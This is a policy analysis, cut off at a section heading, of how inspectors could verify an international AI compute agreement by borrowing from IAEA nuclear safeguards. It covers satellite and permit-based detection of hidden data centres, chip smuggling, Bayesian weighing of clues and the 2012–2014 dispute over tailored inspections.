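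Syria shows how long an undeclared site can stay out of reach. Israel bombed a nearly complete reactor there in 2007, and in 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance for failing to declare nuclear activities. The case was settled only after Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. According to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia welcomes UN nuclear watchdog’s decision to end Syria nuclear probe*, the new authorities led inspectors to the remains and disclosed other sites. The Board closed the case in September 2026, 19 years after the bombing.

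The nuclear agreement that the United States and Saudi Arabia signed in July 2026 does not give inspectors the right to name a place for inspection that the state has not declared. Khaleej Times' *US says it reaches nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026) reported that the agreement lets the kingdom enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel but does not include an Additional Protocol. Reuters later saw the text on inspections. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*, inspectors may go anywhere on a "covered site" with two hours' notice if they are already there and 24 hours' notice otherwise, which are the same notice periods as in the Additional Protocol.

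Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, called the outcome "very satisfactory" in November but acknowledged that the protocol provides more access. He was then a candidate for UN secretary-general and needed the US not to oppose him, so his praise is weak evidence that the arrangement is adequate. In the arrangement's favour, Gulf News' *US Saudi nuclear agreement 'satisfactory': IAEA* quotes him as telling the Board that the agency would have information about and access to any conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication or reprocessing site. Saudi Arabia had also agreed to further voluntary measures, and it has a comprehensive agreement, so the agency could still request a special inspection. Diplomats told Reuters that the Board had approved the text, according to The Times of Israel's *UN nuclear watchdog chief*, but the US Congress had yet to approve the deal.

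The text also allows enrichment and reprocessing only at covered sites. A hidden plant would violate the agreement, but the rule gives inspectors no way to find one. An AI agreement on the same pattern would ban undeclared data centres and let inspectors into declared ones within a day. In Norland, this access would help inspectors detect an undeclared training run in a declared data centre, and they would notice if declared chips were missing. It would not help them find the building where those chips had been taken, or one full of chips that were never registered.

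Complementary access would need some redesign before it could fill this gap. Nuclear inspectors can use environmental sampling as a discreet first step, but a hidden data centre leaves no particles to collect. AI inspectors would have to start by looking at the building, its power supply and its cooling, and they would need the right to go inside if these suggested large-scale computing. Special arrangements could protect secrets unrelated to the inspection.

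If inspectors had to give 24 hours' notice, they could still find an undeclared data centre, but they would arrive too late to catch a training run in progress. Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 servers weighing about 160 tonnes. A big crew with trucks might remove them in a day, but the transformers, cooling plant and cables would remain. The operator can stop the training run in seconds, then move the model weights and wipe the machines before inspectors arrive. Inspectors would have grounds to ask why Norland had an undeclared hall with 14 megawatts of power, but they might never learn what had been computed there.

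An agreement would still need a formal procedure like the special inspection for a state that refused access. This procedure would be worth keeping separate from ordinary visits, so that a question about one warehouse did not become a diplomatic crisis. The agreement could allow each state a fixed number of short-notice visits a year to any location, without implying an accusation, and reserve the formal request for cases that these visits could not resolve.

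Such visits are useful only if inspectors have some idea where to go. Suppose 300 buildings in Norland draw enough power to run 10,000 chips, one of them is a hidden data centre, and the agreement allows 15 visits a year. If inspectors chose at random, they would have a 5 per cent chance of reaching the hidden data centre in a year. If other information narrowed the list to 30 buildings, the chance would be 50 per cent.

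## Open-source and third-party evidence, and how to weigh it

Inspectors with fifteen short-notice visits are ten times as likely to visit a hidden site if they choose from 30 suspect buildings instead of 300. The state's declaration cannot provide the clues to shorten the list, because it leaves out the site they are looking for. Nuclear inspectors look for those clues in published material and information from other governments.

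### How the IAEA gathers outside information

The agency set up a unit to analyse open sources in 1991, the year inspectors discovered Iraq's undeclared programme. Its analysts now use a database called the Open Source Information System. Software searches the web for chosen keywords about nuclear materials and technology and copies the results into the database, including news reports, government publications, scientific papers, social media posts, photographs and videos. According to Krawec, it collects new items twice a day. It tags each one with the country, facility, publisher and stage of the fuel cycle, and an AI model ranks the items by likely relevance. An analyst then confirms or discards each item and corrects any wrong tags. Each analyst covers a set of countries and spends between five minutes and an hour a day on this work.

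Specialists also check whether a source is credible and whether its technical details make sense. If a respected journal publishes a paper on converting uranium, the agency may write to the state for clarification or send inspectors. The state evaluation group then compares the outside material with the state's declarations and the agency's own results. For example, the IAEA explained in 2014 that it can compare a state's declared stock of depleted uranium with a directory of the world's radiotherapy centres, because some radiotherapy machines contain depleted uranium as shielding. If a state has many such machines but has declared no depleted uranium, its declaration may be incomplete.

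In 2014 the agency was receiving about 700,000 accounting entries a year from states, compared with about 150 reports of nuclear purchases that suppliers had refused. It had found some third-party information accurate and some not credible. It always raises the matter with the state concerned first, which resolves most cases.

The exposure of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz is a well-known case of outside information leading to a finding. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed the site at a press conference in Washington and described it as a plant for producing nuclear fuel. That December, a private American research group published satellite images and argued that the plant would enrich uranium in centrifuges. IAEA inspectors confirmed this when they visited in February 2003. Building the plant had not itself broken the rules, because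 Iran still followed the old rule of 180 days' notice. But the agency kept investigating, and in June 2003 it reported that Iran had failed to declare uranium it had imported in 1991. Later that year inspectors found particles of enriched uranium at a workshop in Tehran, and Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas.

The exiles correctly identified the site's location but were slightly wrong about its purpose. Their tip was still useful because inspectors could go to the site, ask for records and take samples.

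### What images and permits show about data centres

Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, keeps a public map of AI data centres. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced the map in November 2025, when it covered 13 American sites. A year later it covered 96 sites, with a total of 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment. One of the five largest was in Malaysia.

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers usually start their search for a site with a company announcement, news report, database or social media post. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land, then compared the buildings there with a known Amazon site in Indiana. They distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or factory by its combination of outdoor cooling units, rows of backup generators and an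 electrical substation. Because backup generators run on diesel and pollute the air, American operators normally need an air quality permit, which may give the number and size of the generators.

To estimate power, the researchers count the cooling units and measure their fans:

computing power in MW = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two large fans each gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit implied. The researchers then estimate the number of chips from the power and what they know about the owner's chip purchases.

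Epoch acknowledges that, judging by manufacturers' specifications, a unit's true cooling capacity could be twice or half the estimate. The estimates came to between 77 and 118 per cent of the available reference values, but this is a weak test because Epoch had adjusted the model using those same values. Epoch thinks 80 per cent of its computing-power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. It once wrongly calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it had mistaken the type of cooling. Amazon's standard buildings can each house tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

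An error of this size limits what an inspectorate can prove about a declared site from images. If a state declares 100,000 H100s and the cooling matches, an error factor of 1.4 means the actual number could be anywhere from about 71,000 to 140,000. The state could add 10,000 undeclared chips to the building without producing a noticeable discrepancy.

The type of chip also matters, because an analyst who knew only a site's power supply could badly misjudge its computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a campus in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 170 megawatts of computing equipment, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. Colossus 2, in Memphis, has 946 megawatts of computing equipment, equivalent to 1.1 million H100s. Each megawatt in Memphis therefore does about two and a half times as much computing as one at Horinger, where Huawei uses its own chips.

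Horinger shows how much outsiders can learn about a Chinese site. Epoch dated the start of land clearing to October 2023 and judged that the first building was running by June 2025. Spinning fans are one sign that a building is running, and they appear as coloured smears in satellite images because the satellite records different colours at slightly different moments. In March 2026, water vapour above some cooling towers suggested that the building was still working. But neither the fans nor the vapour can show what the chips were computing. The site's chips were equivalent to about 19,000 H100s at that time. At 40 per cent utilisation, they could finish a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about 15 days. The next dated observation came 68 days later, so a run of that size could have started and finished between observations.

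The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a non-profit research organisation, compared satellite images of data centres with what companies and utilities had announced. Its *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* covers a 100-megawatt site under construction in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis. FAS put dated images in order, identified each stage of construction or piece of equipment, and checked it against the public record.

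An image of the Ajman site from 14 October 2024 supported the developer's announcement the next day that work had begun. In April 2025 the developer announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was still incomplete in August. FAS acknowledges that the company may have meant something different by "steel structures". In Memphis, the author found three substations and inferred that one could supply about 150 megawatts because it was as large as another whose capacity was public. The utility's figures broadly confirmed this estimate. Aerial photographs had earlier shown 35 gas turbines on the site, when permits covered only 15.

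These results show that images can expose a false or premature claim about a site whose location is public. FAS considers them poorly suited to finding data centres at unknown locations, because many of the buildings look generic. They are better for tracking construction than for monitoring a finished site, where little changes outside.

Epoch AI's coverage figures estimate how much of the world's AI compute its researchers have mapped, which is different from a detection rate. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quoted 15 per cent in November 2025. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 44 per cent for September 2026, and the figure for early December was 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 79. Many sites are missing only because the researchers have not reached them yet or have given priority to larger ones. The mapped sites belong mostly to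 companies that announced them, so the figures are weak evidence of whether researchers would find a site that a government wanted to hide.

### Could anyone find the 14-megawatt site?

Epoch warns that many data centres below about 100 megawatts may be missing from its map and could add up to a lot of compute. The hidden site in Norland, with 10,000 H100s, draws only 14 megawatts. However, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, so Norland's site would be just large enough to detect.

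Epoch's figure is about whether anyone will notice a site at all, while the lower figure comes from a test of whether software can recognise a data centre in a satellite image. Joshua Clymer, who built the software, reported that it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which was 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this single study. A small test also leaves the true success rate uncertain. If software recognised 20 sites out of 20, its true rate could still be as low as 86 per cent.

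Their physical argument is more convincing than the test. A site with 10,000 H100s can fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs as much cooling equipment as a much larger building normally has. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. Smaller sites can use ordinary-looking cooling equipment. The table combines their descriptions with the earlier calculation of training times.

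| H100s | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Time for 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Time for 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant, unusual for the building | 289 days | 2.9 days |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | 7.9 years | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.14 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 79 years | 289 days |

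The single sites that are hardest to see are too slow to matter if the threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but if it is 10<sup>24</sup>, a site that looks like a supermarket can complete a forbidden run in a month.

Even the favourable case will get harder as hardware improves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) cites an estimate that chips deliver about 1.6 times as much performance per watt each year. At that rate, a site with the same computing power as Norland's would need less than 10 megawatts within nine months.

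The discussion so far assumes that nobody is hiding the cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten say that active concealment could hide sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think hiding the largest would be difficult. A state might not need the grid, where a large new customer could attract attention. Scher and Thiergart point out that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply about that much electricity. A state might also build on the seabed. Teague (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, considers finding underwater data centres by heat, sound and images, and notes that nobody had seriously studied how easy they are to detect.

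Koopmanschap and Barten assess each detection method at four sizes of site but don't calculate an overall chance of detection. They think it depends on what intelligence agencies can achieve by combining methods, which is hard to judge from public information. An inspectorate could get a better estimate by testing its own analysts. Member states could each prepare several disguised sites, with power and cooling equipment but no forbidden work, and see how many the analysts found. This would measure performance only against the disguises the testers thought of, but it would still be better than an untested guess.

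Even moderately accurate analysis would help inspectors narrow down Norland's 300 candidate buildings. Suppose analysts have an 80 per cent chance of flagging the hidden data centre and wrongly flag 10 per cent of the other buildings. They would flag about 31 buildings in total. Inspectors who visited 15 of those would have a 39 per cent chance of reaching the right one, compared with 5 per cent if they chose 15 of the 300 at random.

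### Smuggled and untraced chips

A hidden data centre needs chips, and smuggling cases show how many can leave the official trade. Epoch AI has gathered evidence of smuggling from indictments and investigative journalism. American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting Nvidia chips worth $2.5 billion to an intermediary that sent them to China. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips between April and July 2025. Bloomberg has suggested that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported from Nvidia.

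The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases are allegations, but the alleged quantities are large enough to matter. If a chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, $2.5 billion buys about 62,500 chips, enough for six sites like the one in Norland. In the Megaspeed case, journalists essentially attempted a material balance from outside. An inspectorate with serial numbers and access to the buildings could settle the matter in days.

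Epoch estimates how much computing power smugglers have taken into China by using known smuggling cases in a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen values. The simulation can reflect uncertainty about those cases, but the number of undiscovered cases remains partly a guess.

Sales records allow a broader check. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China as a whole and the rest to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, but it is still a hundred times the number of chips Norland needs.

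Estimates for whole countries have the same limitation. Outside mapping matters most in China, which has many lawful sites. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China had 633 large or very large data centres in 2023. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) cites a count of more than 250 AI data centres that China had built or announced by mid-2024. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* estimates China's computing power from both supply and demand, at 2.5 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. That is a close match for work of this kind, but the difference of 300,000 chips could equip 30 hidden sites with 10,000 chips each.

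Suppliers might help narrow such gaps. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies equipping data centres could hand over records privately. Sellers of chips and cooling equipment could also report suspicious orders they had refused, as some governments do for nuclear goods.

### Adding up uncertain clues

A smuggling charge or a large chiller rarely proves anything by itself, so inspectors need a consistent way to combine clues. Bayes' theorem provides one:

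new odds = old odds × (chance of the clue if there is a violation / chance of the clue if there is none)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. A clue with a ratio of 1 turns up equally often in both cases, so it should not change anyone's mind.

As an illustration, suppose analysts begin with a 5 per cent chance that Norland has a hidden data centre, or odds of 1 to 19. They then learn that Norland has imported industrial chillers for no known building. If such a purchase is six times as likely from a state with a hidden data centre, the odds rise to 6 to 19, or 24 per cent. An engineer who knows nothing about the chillers later describes a secret computing project. If such a report is four times as likely when the project exists, the odds rise to 24 to 19, or 56 per cent.

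If the second piece of evidence had instead been a newspaper article about the chillers, drawn from the same customs record, it would have added nothing, and the figure should have stayed at 24 per cent. An analyst who treated the article as new evidence and multiplied the odds by six again would reach 65 per cent. Automatic collection makes this mistake easier, because a popular story can enter the database 50 times under 50 publishers' names. An AI version of the IAEA's system should therefore record where each publisher got its information.

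Sources can depend on each other in less obvious ways than copying. FAS and Epoch both describe the equipment at the first Colossus site, but FAS used Epoch's annotated images, which the FAS author had helped prepare. If Epoch had mislabelled a row of chillers, FAS could easily have repeated the error. The utility's announcement about the substations is much better corroboration because it came from the organisation supplying the power.

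Finding nothing is also evidence if the search was good enough to find something. For example, a search might detect a hidden data centre 80 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm 10 per cent of the time. If it finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22, and a 5 per cent prior probability that the state has a hidden data centre falls to about 1 per cent. If it reports a find, the probability rises from 5 per cent to only about 30 per cent, because false alarms in innocent states outnumber true detections.

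A second search of the same quality would lower the 1 per cent to about 0.3 per cent, but only if it would miss a site for different reasons than the first. Suppose Norland has put its chips in a mine with its own generator. Satellite images show no cooling equipment, and the power company has no record of an unusual customer. Both searches miss the site because of the same precaution, so the second clean result adds little evidence.

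Choosing the inputs is harder than doing the arithmetic. Inspectors can estimate how often lawful states buy unexplained chillers by looking at many lawful states, but they have no comparable record of states caught hiding AI data centres, so half of each ratio is a judgement. The starting probability, or prior, matters just as much. Given the chillers and the engineer's report, a prior of 1 per cent rises to about 20 per cent, while a prior of 20 per cent rises to 86 per cent. Two analysts who agree about every piece of evidence could therefore still disagree about whether to demand a visit.

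### Restricted images, planted reports and a secret lawful site

Suppose Norland closes its permit database, bans survey flights and pays commercial satellite companies not to sell images of its territory. This is weak evidence that it is hiding a data centre, because many countries restrict images of military areas for ordinary reasons. If 60 per cent of states with a hidden data centre would take these steps, and 40 per cent of states without one would too, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, which raises a prior probability of 5 per cent to about 7 per cent.

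The restrictions do more harm by weakening the search. If they cut its chance of finding a hidden site from 80 to 30 per cent, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of only 0.78. Together, the restrictions and the clean result leave the analysts' estimate of the probability of a hidden site at about 6 per cent, slightly above where it started. The analysts should report that they could not assess the country properly and should not treat the absence of findings as reassurance.

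Norland could not block every source. Satellites can pass overhead without permission, and in 2014 the IAEA had contracts with about 20 image suppliers. American and Soviet arms control treaties forbade each side to interfere with the other's satellites, and an AI agreement could extend that rule by forbidding states to buy up commercial images. It could also require states to keep publishing any permits that were public when they signed.

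Rivals can also weaken this evidence by planting false reports. Suppose a genuine report of a secret project would emerge in 30 per cent of states that had one, and a mistaken report in 5 per cent of states that did not, giving the ratio of six used above. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that a rival has invented a report, whether or not the project exists, the chances of seeing a report rise to 37 and 14.5 per cent. The ratio falls to about 2.6, and a report raises the probability of a violation from 5 to 12 per cent instead of 24.

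Covert campaigns about data centres already exist. According to the Washington think tank FDD (2026), OpenAI identified an operation that produced social media comments and images blaming American data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI believes a Chinese technology company working for provincial governments was responsible. Masley, in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, considers the evidence of Chinese influence on American opposition to data centres weak. He may well be right, but a false report of a hidden data centre would have to mislead only a few analysts rather than a large public.

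A rival could also use false reports to waste inspectors' time, which is partly why governments object to the use of foreign intelligence. If the inspectorate receives 60 equally plausible addresses and only one is real, inspectors who visit 15 of them have a 25 per cent chance of reaching the real one. Analysts can protect themselves by asking for details that would be hard to invent, such as a delivery date that they can check against shipping records. They should also ask whether a source had access to the facts and who would gain from the accusation. A state under suspicion can plant evidence too, such as a false building plan that labels its data centre a cold store.

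In the hardest case, all the observations are accurate. Suppose satellite images show a guarded hall on a Norland army base with 14 megawatts of power, large chillers and no public permit. Norland says the hall is for codebreaking and weather forecasting. If 90 per cent of states with a secret training site would have such a hall, but so would 45 per cent of innocent states, the likelihood ratio is 2. The chance of a violation rises to just under 10 per cent, and better pictures of the hall will not change it much because the hall would look the same under either explanation.

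Under the reference agreement, Norland had to declare the hall if it contains enough covered chips to count as a large data centre. Failing to declare it would be a violation even if the hall were used only for weather forecasting. If Norland did declare it, inspectors need a way to rule out a large training run without reading the codebreakers' work. They could count the chips and check whether fast links join them. Ten thousand chips in separate groups of 100, with only slow connections between the groups, would be poorly suited to one large run.

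An exemption for military computing would avoid these arguments but make violations easier to hide. Comprehensive nuclear safeguards let a state withdraw material for a permitted military use, such as submarine fuel, under an arrangement with the IAEA. A similar clause for chips would let a government move its most sensitive training to an army base, where analysts couldn't tell it from lawful work using outside evidence. The number of lawful sites adds to the problem. A test that wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the 633 large data centres that Hanso counts in China would produce about 63 false alarms in that country alone.

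### Comparison with nuclear evidence

Large AI sites are in some ways easier to watch than nuclear plants. Companies announce them to attract investors and customers, local officials issue permits, and the cooling equipment has to release heat outdoors. Epoch's researchers could follow Horinger without China's help. A centrifuge plant is much harder to recognise from above because it uses comparatively little power and can sit underground, as the main halls at Natanz do. The AI industry also depends on a small number of suppliers, so a buyer of 10,000 chips leaves records with several companies unless it uses smugglers.

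For small sites, open-source and third-party evidence is more informative about nuclear work than about AI work. A country has only a few plausible reasons to import centrifuge parts, whereas thousands of businesses buy chillers and servers. A suspicious nuclear purchase therefore tends to be stronger evidence of a violation than a suspicious computing purchase. Nuclear inspectors can also follow up a weak tip by testing for enriched uranium particles, which can persist in an undeclared workshop for years after work stops. AI inspectors have no equally strong test.

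Inspectors may also have less time to act on outside evidence under an AI agreement. Six months passed between the press conference about Natanz and the inspectors' visit, and the main plant was still under construction when they arrived. In six months, a hidden site with 20,000 H100s could have finished a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

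## Tailored inspections and subjective judgement

Suppose two countries run identical reactors and store the same amount of spent fuel. In 1990, IAEA inspectors would have checked both stores on the same timetable. Under integrated safeguards, they may now visit the more trusted country's store less often. This saves inspectors' time, but it requires IAEA officials to make a choice that governments can call unfair. An AI inspectorate would face the same choice when weighing evidence about data centres.

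### From a common timetable to individual plans

From the late 1980s, the IAEA used the Safeguards Criteria to decide how often inspectors visited a site and how much they did there, based only on the type of facility and the type and quantity of nuclear material. The agency aimed for a 20, 50 or 90 per cent chance of detecting a diversion, depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection. It assumed that any state might be able to turn diverted material into a weapon, so nobody had to judge whether a particular state could.

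Under a state-level approach, the IAEA ranks its technical objectives for each state and puts more effort into the important ones. According to the agency, an objective ranks higher if the state has the skills to follow that route to a weapon, if the material is close to usable in a weapon, or if several routes share the same step. Staff also consider how well the agency could detect that step. If two countries have identical reactors, the one that also has a laboratory where technicians can handle spent fuel might therefore get more inspections.

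The change was smaller than the argument about it made it seem. In 2014 the agency had individual plans only for states with the broader conclusion. Even for those states, it had started from the Criteria and then reduced some inspections. For other states with comprehensive agreements, it intended to keep the Criteria as the main basis for work at declared sites.

The agency may consider six state-specific factors when it writes and carries out a plan:

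| Factor | What the IAEA looks at, for example | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Type of agreement and latest conclusion | Whether the state has an Additional Protocol and the broader conclusion | Objectives and available measures |
| Nuclear fuel cycle and related technical capabilities | Plants, material, research, imports, ability to build enrichment equipment | Routes and their ranking |
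| Capabilities of the state's accounting system | National inspections, measuring equipment, accuracy of accounts | Joint inspections, use of national data |
| Ability to use certain measures | Remote cameras, unannounced visits, electronic mailboxes | Choice of measures |
| Nature and scope of cooperation | Late reports, access, answers to questions, visas | Focus and frequency of work |
| The agency's experience in the state | Unresolved anomalies, delayed samples, power cuts, local security | Measures, frequency, evaluation of results |

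### Whether tailoring saves money

The IAEA's main argument for tailoring inspections is that its workload grows faster than its budget. In the five years before the 2014 report, it took on 14 per cent more nuclear material and 136 more facilities and other locations, without a matching increase in resources. If inspectors can skip checks that add little in one country, they have more time for more useful ones.

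To show that this works, the IAEA compared three groups of states:

| Group in 2014 | States | Share of safeguarded material | Share of safeguards budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored plan and broader conclusion | 53 | 75% | About 50% |
| Additional Protocol, no broader conclusion | 54 | About 2% | About 8% |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 55 | 2% | More than 20% |

The agency spent about six times as much per unit of material on the second group as on the first, and at least 15 times as much on the third. However, the first group cost the most per state, about six times as much as the second. The first group included Japan, Germany and Canada, whose large nuclear industries spread the fixed costs of inspection over a lot of material. The third included Iran, where the agency was investigating many unanswered questions. Such differences would produce much of this pattern even if every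 state had the same kind of plan.

A better test would compare the same states before and after they received a tailored plan, while accounting for new equipment. By the end of 2013, the agency had 278 remote monitoring systems at 123 facilities, which can replace some visits whether or not a plan is tailored. The IAEA (2025) reported over 3,000 inspections at more than 1,300 facilities in 2024, but that total does not show how many inspections the old Criteria would have required. The agency probably saves some effort in states with the broader conclusion, but its figures do not establish how much.

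### The dispute of 2012–2014

In September 2012 the General Conference, where all IAEA member states are represented, asked the Director General to explain the state-level concept. According to Hibbs and colleagues, several governments had complained that they had no clear description of it, and some feared it would lead to politically motivated conclusions. The first report, in August 2013, prompted so many questions that the Secretariat sorted them into eight subjects and held six technical meetings before issuing the longer report of August 2014.

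Russia led the criticism. *IAEA Safeguards Development and Russia's National Interest* (Hibbs, 2014) traced Russia's new assertiveness to about July 2012, when President Putin told his ambassadors to defend Russian interests more vigorously. Russian diplomats also knew that senior IAEA staff who had worked for American government laboratories and agencies had done much to shape the new system. Hibbs still thought that Russia's questions were good and that the IAEA had to answer them.

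The longer report gave assurances that tailored plans would create no new rights or obligations, and that the agency would not use them to get information or access that only an Additional Protocol allows. It also said the agency would not shift inspections from one group of states to another. The six factors would exclude political considerations, and the agency would use them consistently for all states.

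Governments then argued over how much of this to write into the General Conference's yearly resolution. The IAEA's *Record of the Fourth Meeting* (2015) covers the committee debate of 24 September 2014. Russia, which asked for the most, wanted another report within a year for the Board to act on, including a clarified list of factors to make it "objective and exhaustive". Other states were uneasy too. Brazil proposed listing the assurances one by one, Argentina said it still had specific technical and legal concerns, and Egypt wanted firmer wording. Belarus called Russia's proposals a good starting point, but Sweden feared that they would polarise the discussion, and the United States objected that some went well beyond what the Secretariat had promised.

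In the committee, Russia proposed a sentence saying that accounting for nuclear material should remain the primary basis for drawing conclusions. Australia objected, and Canada suggested limiting the sentence to conclusions that nobody had diverted declared material. The head of planning in the Safeguards Department preferred Canada's version. If Russia's wording had prevailed, the agency would have had a weaker basis for conclusions about the completeness of states' declarations, which rest mostly on other evidence.

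The General Conference adopted its resolution by consensus. The resolution required close consultation with each state on its plan and the state's agreement on practical arrangements for any new measures in the field. It also asked the Director General to report again in 2015.

Russia accepted the result but objected to the factors. In *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, delivered at a safeguards symposium that October, Berdennikov (2014) praised the old Criteria as naturally resistant to politics because the same kind of facility got the same treatment whatever the country's alliances. He warned that the new system could turn safeguards into a way to put pressure on some countries or "a means for rewarding their political loyalty". He called the factors on cooperation and past experience subjective because both depended on the Secretariat's opinion, and said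 the one on technical capabilities was so vague that almost anything could count. He also distrusted information from third parties.

Berdennikov was right that the list was less complete than the IAEA claimed. The agency had fixed the six factors but gave most of their contents only as examples, so it could add a new kind of evidence under "cooperation" without adding a seventh factor. His charge of subjectivity is only partly right. The IAEA can establish as fact that a report arrived 40 days late, but it has to judge how many extra inspections the delay justifies, and the 2014 report contains no rule for that.

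Hibbs says that governments and the IAEA had agreed in principle to reward transparent states with fewer routine inspections. That does not in itself support the charge about loyalty, because a government can open its sites whoever its allies are. But if the agency gives friendly governments credit for openness more easily than hostile ones, it is rewarding loyalty in practice. Outsiders could test for this by comparing how the agency treated similar facts in different countries, but its plans for individual states are internal documents.

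Daniel Joyner, an American professor of international law, was more critical in *Supplementary Document to the IAEA DG's 2013 Report on the State Level* (2014), a post on his blog, Arms Control Law. He argued that the agency would pay less attention to "good states" and concentrate on suspect ones, chosen on subjective and political grounds. It would in effect assume that those states had bad intent and monitor every route to a bomb, even without evidence that they had tried any of them. He could not imagine the nuclear powers accepting such treatment.

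He partly misreads the method. The agency lists routes even for the states it trusts most, so listing one doesn't imply that a state intends to use it. He is fairer about unequal attention, since states with the broader conclusion do get lighter checks. But many other states lack that conclusion because they have refused or delayed the Additional Protocol, not because the agency dislikes them. His last point is harder to dismiss for AI, because an agreement would have to apply such an assessment to the United States and China.

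In 2015 the General Conference called for the agency to apply state-level safeguards in strict accordance with existing agreements, which ended the formal dispute. The joint Russian–American paper of 2020 found a good deal of common ground. Its four writers included Laura Rockwood, a former senior IAEA lawyer. Hibbs and colleagues defended the state-level concept as a new name for something the agency had been doing since the mid-1990s, but found that the IAEA had not explained in detail how its evaluation groups avoid errors and bias. They recommended that it publish more about its procedures, performance indicators and quality checks, since little of this was sensitive.

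The wording of later resolutions suggests that the concern lasted. In 2015 the IAEA General Conference noted that the agency sought efficiency "without compromising effectiveness". By 2020 the Conference had added professionalism, impartiality and non-discrimination to the corresponding passage. The Secretariat has since standardised its procedures, but Russia still wants the Board to decide on the concept as a whole.

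Iran shows why cooperation remains the most contested factor. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) responded to the Board's request for "a full account of Iran's cooperation". In September 2026, according to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw, the Board urged Iran to reverse its withdrawal of inspector designations, which are its approvals of particular inspectors. Anyone can check that Iran withdrew the designations, but inspectors' lack of access is harder to interpret. AFP (2026) reports that they have been unable to reach key Iranian nuclear facilities since Israel and the United States attacked the country in June 2025. An evaluator has to decide how much of the lost access to count as a refusal to cooperate and how much as a result of the war.

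### How the IAEA reaches its yearly conclusion

The agency's annual conclusion about each state involves similar judgement. An evaluation group for the state writes a report with proposed findings, a division director approves it, and an internal committee reviews it. Staff have to decide, without a formula, whether inspectors did enough, whether the government's explanations settled the open questions, and whether any remaining issues matter. The IAEA draws a conclusion when it has found no indication that, "in its judgement, would constitute a safeguards concern".

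The IAEA publishes the same "no indication" sentence whether its inspectors had a 90 per cent or a 30 per cent chance of finding a violation. The agency can state its detection probability for declared sites, but its plans describe the work needed on undeclared material only in more general terms. Hibbs and colleagues wanted to know how it measures its performance on undeclared material. They also noted that the IAEA had acknowledged in 2002 that all its conclusions are uncertain, and suggested that it repeat this in its yearly reports.

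The broader conclusion permits lighter checks afterwards, which give inspectors fewer chances to find a reason to withdraw it. The agency guards against this by reconsidering the conclusion every year and continuing to look for undeclared activity. It also grants the conclusion to new states slowly. According to Hibbs and colleagues, 70 states had it for 2018, and the IAEA gives 75 for 2024, when Morocco received it for the first time.

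An AI inspectorate could make its conclusions more informative by separating what its inspectors counted from what its analysts judged. For Norland, it might report that inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of noticing if 1 per cent of the declared chips were missing, and that they found none missing. It could then report that it had found no undeclared data centre, and that its analysts had recently found 12 of 20 disguised test sites. Governments would still disagree, but they would know that they disagreed about whether finding 12 out of 20 was good enough.

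The agreement could also settle some questions before any dispute over a violation. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a hypothetical American–Chinese agreement under which both sides declare large training runs and decide in advance what counts as a significant breach and what its consequences are. A run 1 per cent over the threshold, declared a week late, might then lead only to a correction. Inspectors would still have to judge whether an unexplained pattern in the records was a training run.

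### The same six factors for AI

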